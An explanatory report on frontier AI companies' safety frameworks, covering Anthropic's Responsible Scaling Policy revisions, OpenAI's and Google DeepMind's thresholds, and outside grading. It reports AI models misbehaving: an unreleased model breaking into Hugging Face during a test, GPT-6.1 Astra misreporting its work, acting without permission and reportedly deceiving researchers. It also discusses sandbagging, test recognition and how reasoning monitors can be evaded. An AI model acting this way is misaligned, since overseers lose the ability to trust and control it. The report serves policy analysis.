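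For most of the others, the dates are good evidence that the commitments led them to publish. No signatory published a first framework between early July 2024 and the end of January 2025. Seven then did so within fifteen days, on either side of the deadline, and none has done so since. Companies that were going to publish anyway would be unlikely to cluster like this. Legal duties are a less likely cause because the EU's code of practice and California's law on frameworks came later in 2025, though some companies may have anticipated them.

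Companies that did not sign offer a rougher comparison. Of the sixteen that made the White House promises, ten also signed at Seoul, and eight of those published frameworks. None of the other six published one, but several of them hardly develop models of their own. DeepSeek and Alibaba build advanced models but did not sign at Seoul, and neither is among Zhu's twelve. The three Chinese companies that signed published nothing either, so in China signing made no visible difference. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit that had not signed, and the social enterprise Concordia AI produced the best-known Chinese framework.

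The deadline probably caused several large companies to publish frameworks, or at least to publish them when they did. The new frameworks often covered less than the three early ones, which had all nine of METR's elements. Only three of the nine newcomers' frameworks had all nine. The publication dates do not show that any company tested more carefully or held back a model because of Seoul. Publication did make it possible to detect when a company loosened its promises. Zhu needed the published earlier version of Meta's framework to show that Meta had narrowed it.

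## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the company frameworks, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. It has since revised the policy eight times. Several of its models have come close to the policy's thresholds, so there is a record of what the company did when keeping its promise became burdensome.

### Safety levels, thresholds and tests

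The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 systems, such as a chess program, posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave users little information they could not find with a search engine. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at this level. ASL-3 models would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on their own to a limited degree. The policy did not yet define ASL-4. Anthropic promised to write the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below.

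Each level includes a security standard to protect a model's weights from theft and a deployment standard to make a released model hard to misuse. In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term "ASL" to mean only these safeguards and began using capability thresholds to determine which ones a model needs. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, models at the time needed ASL-2, while ASL-3 was for riskier abilities, such as helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or doing AI research autonomously.

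The first version of the policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months, and also whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer of effective compute between a model that triggered a warning and one that was actually dangerous.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

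### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls, which its public log of updates still lists (Anthropic, 2026). Staff finished the latest round of tests three days late and replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without amending the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and then rewrote several of the relevant rules.

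The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason for each of the main changes in the second generation of the policy.

| Version | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements made after training | The short interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
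| 2.0 | Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| 2.0 | The ability to survive and copy itself autonomously triggers ASL-3 | The same ability triggers more testing and faster preparation | At the level first considered, it would not need ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | A list of specific ASL-3 safeguards | An overall standard that the safeguards must meet | Flexibility as knowledge of risks improves |
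| 2.1, March 2025 | Tests for the next level ready by the time models reach the current one | A review of all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated insider or any state-compromised one | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse through jailbreaks is likelier |

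Anthropic missed a three-month testing deadline by three days and doubled the interval to six months. The extension looks bad but has a reasonable basis, since rushed testers tend to underestimate what a model can do. Removing the safety buffer is harder to defend. Anthropic dropped it because nobody could measure it with confidence, which means the first version of the policy had promised a safety margin the company did not know how to deliver.

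The change in the second row made the policy stricter in one respect. Previously, a model stayed at its level unless it passed a particular test. The new rule required Anthropic to be able to argue that the model was safely below the threshold, so doubt became a reason not to keep the model at its level.

### The activation of May 2025

The new rule affected Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the first time the company used ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2.

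The doubt concerned the threshold for CBRN weapons, which covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent. The trial could not show how many participants would have got beyond a plan, and even a good plan is still a long way from a working weapon.

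Anthropic said that it had clearly ruled out every earlier model crossing the threshold but could no longer do so for Opus 4. It did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed it, but under the October 2024 rule the uncertainty was enough to require stronger safeguards. Erring toward caution also risked less harm, since unnecessary safeguards block some legitimate questions about biology, while missing safeguards could contribute to mass deaths.

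The deployment safeguards had several layers, which Anthropic had outlined in October 2024. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to spot dangerous content, read prompts and answers as they appear and can stop an answer halfway. Other classifiers review conversations afterwards, first with a quick check and then in more depth where something seems suspicious. Trusted users with a good reason, such as safety testers, can get exemptions. Staff and paid outsiders look for jailbreaks, and when they find one the company retrains its filters. For security, Anthropic required a second person's approval for access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them, so that copying out such a large file would take a long time.

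Eight days before the release, Anthropic published version 2.2 of the policy, which relaxed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop a skilled employee acting alone. The stated reason is plausible for this threshold, because the danger was large numbers of amateurs using a chatbot without safeguards, and few of them would have an accomplice inside Anthropic. But Anthropic made the change just before it had to declare that it met the standard.

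*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and that the company retrospectively raised its rating of that risk, though it stayed within "low".

### The third version and the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, 2025). If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to stop, even if its rivals did not. However, if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, as long as it publicly acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act.

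Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the exception the starting point. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two columns differ most on models that automate research. In the industry column, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use its product, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. In the company column, Anthropic promises ambitious security research projects, logs of all critical AI development that other AI systems can search, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and a better search for jailbreaks. These measures are useful, but Anthropic could carry out all of them and still be unable to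 make the argument in the industry column.

Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

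The policy still includes a promise to delay, in an appendix that covers three scenarios. All three depend on competitors, and two also involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
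| It has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |

The first scenario requires a comfortable lead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Neither promise to delay therefore covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most.

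In that situation, Anthropic can go ahead by arguing from marginal risk, meaning that its models add little to the danger that others already create. It must then publicly compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve. Their approval is a stronger check than the ordinary procedure, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

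In April, after readers asked about the wording, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The current text goes slightly further and says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Any company is free to pause, and this clause only clarifies that the appendix is not a complete list.

Four smaller updates followed the rewrite. On 2 December 2026, the company's policy page still listed the last of them, version 3.4, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

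| Version | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research is automated when AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Progress in overall AI capabilities doubles | The old words could also mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust has no power to ask for an outside review | The Trust can ask for one, and approves the reviewers | None in the changelog |
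| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel weapons: significant help to expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Novel weapons: the model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | To track the threat more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees see them, and the rest see lightly redacted ones | Some material is too sensitive for a fast-growing company |
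| 3.4 | Unclear whether steady progress counts as acceleration if AI is propping it up | It does not count | A steady trend may simply continue |

### Roadmaps and risk reports

Version 3 added two kinds of public document in exchange for the looser promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments", but it grades itself on them publicly and promises to avoid lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

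So far Anthropic has given itself good grades. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It had also given itself until January 2027 to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal, by its own assessment, on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. A newer goal, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), is to publish a policy framework on how fast AI development should go.

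Risk Reports grew out of a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic reported on the danger that its deployed models might sabotage the company's work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* presents this as practice for requirements the policy might later impose. Version 3 of the policy requires a full report on all major risks every three to six months. Each report must cover released models and some that Anthropic uses only internally, list any lapses in safeguards since the last report, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. A much more capable new model requires a separate analysis between reports.

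The second report came out in August 2026 and runs to 186 pages. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on a chain of claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It lists how each claim might be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats, and notes that the Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review.

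Outside reviewers have publicly disagreed with Anthropic. The first report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to amend the public version of the report. Under the earlier policy, the public would have learned much less about the weak argument and the classifier gap.

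### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

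"Twice the rate" means two ordinary years of progress in one year. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Over two such years it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress means growth by a factor of about 81 in one year, not 2 × 9 = 18.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. METR, which has evaluators embedded in the company, saw the unredacted report. Its reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the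 figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

Outsiders cannot settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

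Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in an amendment to its stock market prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

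Both statements can be true, and acting on a forecast is more cautious, because benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished. But it is unclear what the decision obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If the threshold is met but no particular model has crossed it, the company could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. In November Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

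### Loosening a promise as the threshold nears

The timing of Anthropic's changes gives critics reason to suspect that it loosened its promises when test results started to look awkward, which the invented company Larkspur could also do.

Anthropic dropped its duty to prepare tests for the next level 52 days before it first used ASL-3, and narrowed the security standard eight days before. On 10 February 2026 it admitted that "confidently ruling out" the next research threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, the ability to replace or dramatically accelerate whole teams, and removed the general promise to stop. On 8 July Anthropic ruled that steady progress does not count as acceleration. METR's doubts concern the models in use a week after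 that.

The usual defence is that early thresholds were poorly specified, and the record supports this. Since October 2024 Anthropic has defined the threshold for AI research in five different ways, and it concedes in its changelog that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its first policy would have applied ASL-3 to models that could survive and copy themselves in a limited way, which Anthropic later decided was too low a bar. A company that could never correct such mistakes would end up guarding against the wrong things and would have a reason to write its next promise as vaguely as possible.

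Poor specification of a threshold better explains changing its definition than weakening the consequence of reaching it. Anthropic could have redefined automated research and kept the duty to stop. It could also have kept a lower threshold as an early warning, and the current policy suggests that adding one "may be sensible". The change on insiders altered the safeguards, so it did not correct a badly drafted threshold either.

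Anthropic has reduced what it must do after announcing that a model may be dangerous, but it has also become more willing to make that announcement. It applied ASL-3 when it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive. It declared that the research threshold had been met based on a forecast, in a document for investors, a little over a week before its shares began trading. Version 3.2 also gave the Trust more power.

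### Would pausing alone lower the risk?

The stronger defence of version 3 is that a lone pause might do no good. If Anthropic paused, it would avoid the risk its own models would have added, but the risk from everyone else's models could rise, for example because customers and researchers move to less careful companies. Anthropic's argument requires that increase to be larger than the risk avoided. Anthropic offers no estimate of either, and nobody else has a reliable one.

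*d* could be small or even negative. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the researchers who have broken with Anthropic argue it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. If rivals hurry because Anthropic is close behind or ahead, they may slow down when it does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". It also argues for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. If they would copy a pause too, the collective action problem is smaller than the policy assumes. They may not, since a pause is a far greater sacrifice than most practices that companies have copied.

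The risk *a* also grows as models become more capable, so a lone pause could be pointless with a modest model but worthwhile with a very dangerous one. The old promise rightly tied the decision to capability, but the current text leaves it to the judgement of people who will be under the most commercial pressure when they decide.

Anthropic has since chosen to slow down without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he described the delay as proactive and said no incident had prompted it. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It will also try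 waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, a short version of the limit Amodei wants in law.

Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The delay weakens the claim that pausing alone would be too damaging for a company in this race. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is much shorter than the pause the old policy could have required of a company whose safeguards were not ready. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

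## The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the next two company frameworks after Anthropic's. Like Anthropic, both companies tie safeguards to thresholds, but they define them differently and require different things before staff or customers can use a model. In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold to a model for the first time.

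### What each company tracks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI lists an ability only if the company can measure it and describe a plausible way it could lead to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to stop once it has begun. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in this version because it did not meet these criteria.

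A second list has five subjects for research, including nuclear weapons and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI has not set High or Critical thresholds for these subjects.

Each tracked ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. In self-improvement, a model reaches High if it has the same benefit as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist or if, for several months running, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks). Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress,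 so a speed-up could cross it and still fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. A model reaches the one for stealth, for example, when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could get around basic oversight and significantly undermine human control.

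Google defines its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks by how much harm a model would add. A model reaches the cyber threshold, for example, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google has to estimate the harm before it can say whether a model has reached a threshold, and it gives no figure for "severe". OpenAI does give a figure for severe harm and describes its thresholds mostly as tasks, which outsiders can at least picture. But words like "meaningful" leave OpenAI a lot of room for interpretation too.

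### When they test, and what must be in place

OpenAI tests every frontier model before release. It also tests AI agents meant only for its own staff if they are a substantial advance, and it tests existing models when it changes how people can use them, for instance by releasing the weights. The first round uses automated tests, in which reaching a preset score means that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. If OpenAI needs more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

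Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for release. Google also sets "alert thresholds" a little below the critical levels to warn it that a model may reach one before the next assessment is due.

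The two companies differ most over models they have not released. At the High level, OpenAI requires stronger security while it is still developing the model. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, arguing that background checks and access restrictions deal with the risk from its own employees. It does require safeguards for risky internal uses of a model that has reached a capability level for AI research or stealth, such as letting the model build security systems.

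| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | High and Critical, mostly described as tasks | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels, mostly described as added harm |
| When tests run | Before each frontier release, before use of much stronger internal agents, and after major changes | Before a new model's first external release, and again after a material rise in ability |
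| Before internal use | Security controls at High; for cybersecurity, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Adequate security; other safeguards only for high-risk uses of models at a research or stealth level |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Safeguards that bring the risk to an "acceptable level", with a written safety case at a critical level |
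| Halt to development | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt, but continuing depends on adequate security |
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it | "The appropriate governance function" |

Neither company states how sure it must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, prefers that version to the old one but concludes that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same criticism applies to Google's "acceptable level".

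### Who can make an exception

At OpenAI, staff send the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report that lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguard works. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

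The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can call for information and review decisions. The board can overturn decisions, but the framework does not require its approval beforehand.

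Google does not identify its "governance function," so an outsider can't tell whether the person who accepts a risk also runs the product. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement but says its governance section is thin and its external accountability is limited.

### One biological test under both frameworks

Suppose a new model is tested for its ability to help with biological weapons. With its refusals switched off, it helps people with basic scientific training write much better plans for producing a known pathogen than they could with a search engine.

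At OpenAI, the score passes the company's preset mark, so the Safety Advisory Group has to decide whether the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. The group may want a laboratory study first, because the test covers only plans. If it decides that the model does give such assistance, the model is rated High. Development can continue under stronger security, and staff may use the model, but customers have to wait until OpenAI has adequate safeguards against misuse. These could include training the model to refuse, monitoring for dangerous requests, or limiting access to people the company has vetted.

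The model would be Critical only if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment. The test with novices does not measure either ability.

At Google, the same score would probably pass an alert threshold. Staff would then work out how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Before the general release of a model that has reached the critical level, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google also recommends security designed to keep out insiders and well-resourced criminals, though not the most capable states.

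The companies could disagree about the result because they ask different questions. Say that the model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and that such an attack would kill 10,000 people. The added expected harm is

(0.003 − 0.001) × 10,000 = 20 deaths a year.

These figures are invented, and real estimates would be far less certain. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a novice can now do, so it does not require the calculation. Google has to decide whether 20 expected deaths a year is severe, significant, or neither. If Google chose "significant", the model would reach only the lower, tracked level, and Google could release it without a safety case.

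Both companies measure the added help a model provides against a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. Neither can therefore argue that a model is below the threshold because rivals already sell something just as dangerous. The companies consider rivals later, when choosing safeguards.

### When a rival releases a riskier model

If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical capability level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and show with evidence that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

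Google has no separate clause of this kind. It weighs rivals' models, among other factors, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards. It may also consider its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Google does not promise to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of the rival.

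The argument for these provisions, as in Anthropic's policy, is about marginal risk. A terrorist who can get full instructions from an unprotected model has no need to break into a protected one, so strict filters on the protected model would mostly inconvenience biologists. Google similarly argues that its recommended security levels will have little value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

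That argument is good when the rival's model has no protection, but weaker when the rival's safeguards are merely worse. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of defeating the safeguards on any one model, and that the chances are independent. With two models available, the attacker's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. With five, it is about 41 per cent, roughly four times the risk from one model, even though each company could truthfully call its own product no worse than the others.

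Critics usually object that if all the leading companies adopt such clauses, a single careless release gives each of them grounds to do less, just when the public most needs the careful companies to keep their safeguards in place. OpenAI's framework requires it to stay above the rival's standard, but its own standard could still fall to just above that of the least careful company. If a third company then measures itself against that lower standard, standards can fall further without anyone breaking a rule.

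OpenAI's conditions answer part of this objection, since the public would learn of a reduction and could dispute the reasons. But its Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not attach the same conditions to that judgement. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a decision at OpenAI without an announcement, as is normal procedure at Google.

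### Astra and the Critical threshold

In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test. The monitoring that might have caught it was not running. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's safety framework applies mainly to models that the company is about to deploy. It also covers earlier checkpoints if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest a severe risk, but this offers little protection when the forecasts underestimate the risk.

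On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a separate model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on test results from the previous few days and the views of experts.

OpenAI based this decision on a written threshold and acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. The framework requires a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new, stricter security requirements. It also isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring Astra's written reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including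 during training.

The framework had no standard for the Critical level. OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards as it went and stopped whatever fell short of them, but no one could check this against the framework. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after it became unable to rule out that a model had reached that level.

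OpenAI's explanation that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and put its largest frontier run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. New monitors would check every token and aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI made them mandatory for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. They add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work they monitor, which is better evidence of a change in practice than new policy text.

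The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed there. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own. The announcement set out the safeguards for such a model, and OpenAI released Astra that month as GPT-6 Astra. The framework does not forbid releasing a Critical model whose safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI decided what was good enough when it already had a finished product ready to release.

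### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

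Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking the user for permission. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) goes further, reporting that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

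No capability threshold explains this decision, because Jain's reasons concern how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do. OpenAI had already released the previous Astra at the highest cybersecurity threshold, so a further gain in ability would not have triggered a new one.

Behaviour does matter under the framework once a model is this capable. To show that a model will not cause severe harm by itself, OpenAI may argue that it follows instructions and shows very few signs of deception. Poor results in those areas would weaken that argument. But OpenAI has published no score that a model must reach, so it could have released GPT-6.1 Astra without failing any numerical requirement in the framework. The decision rested on OpenAI's judgement that the model was not reliable enough.

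The decision also involved a sacrifice, because GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI was stricter here than its written thresholds required. But outsiders do not know what standard the company applied, so they won't be able to tell if it uses a lower one for a later model.

OpenAI has begun to write down more of these standards. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an aspiration for now, and was still working on a framework to make the practice official.

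In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. When staff start to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it guards against large-scale misuse and misalignment. The first two stages cover much of what the 2025 framework left to forecasts, including the kind of test in which the Hugging Face break-in happened. OpenAI also began to admit outside assessors in November.

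### How Google treats a model's behaviour

Google also considers a model's behaviour, mainly through the stealth level. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically reassesses the risk from misalignment, including the risk when only its own staff use the model. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it may add measures such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

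This monitoring works only if the model writes down what it is doing. If a company penalised a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentioned a forbidden shortcut, the model might stop taking shortcuts, or it might keep taking them without mentioning them. The monitor would find nothing in either case. Google's framework does not prohibit this kind of training.

Google can also accept a model at the stealth level without extra safeguards of this sort if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The framework sets no pass mark for this, so Google has to judge how much bad behaviour is too much, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

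## How outsiders grade company frameworks

Companies judge their models under rules they wrote themselves, so several outside groups have begun to grade those rules. A grader may ask whether the written framework is good, whether the company follows it, or whether following it makes a catastrophe less likely. The answers can differ, since a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it. Most published grades assess the written framework because that is the part outsiders can read.

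### How a rubric works

Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge compared company statements with 42 safety practices that the British government had proposed. They gave Anthropic 82 per cent and Google DeepMind 75 per cent. Later graders have used harder standards and given both companies far lower marks.

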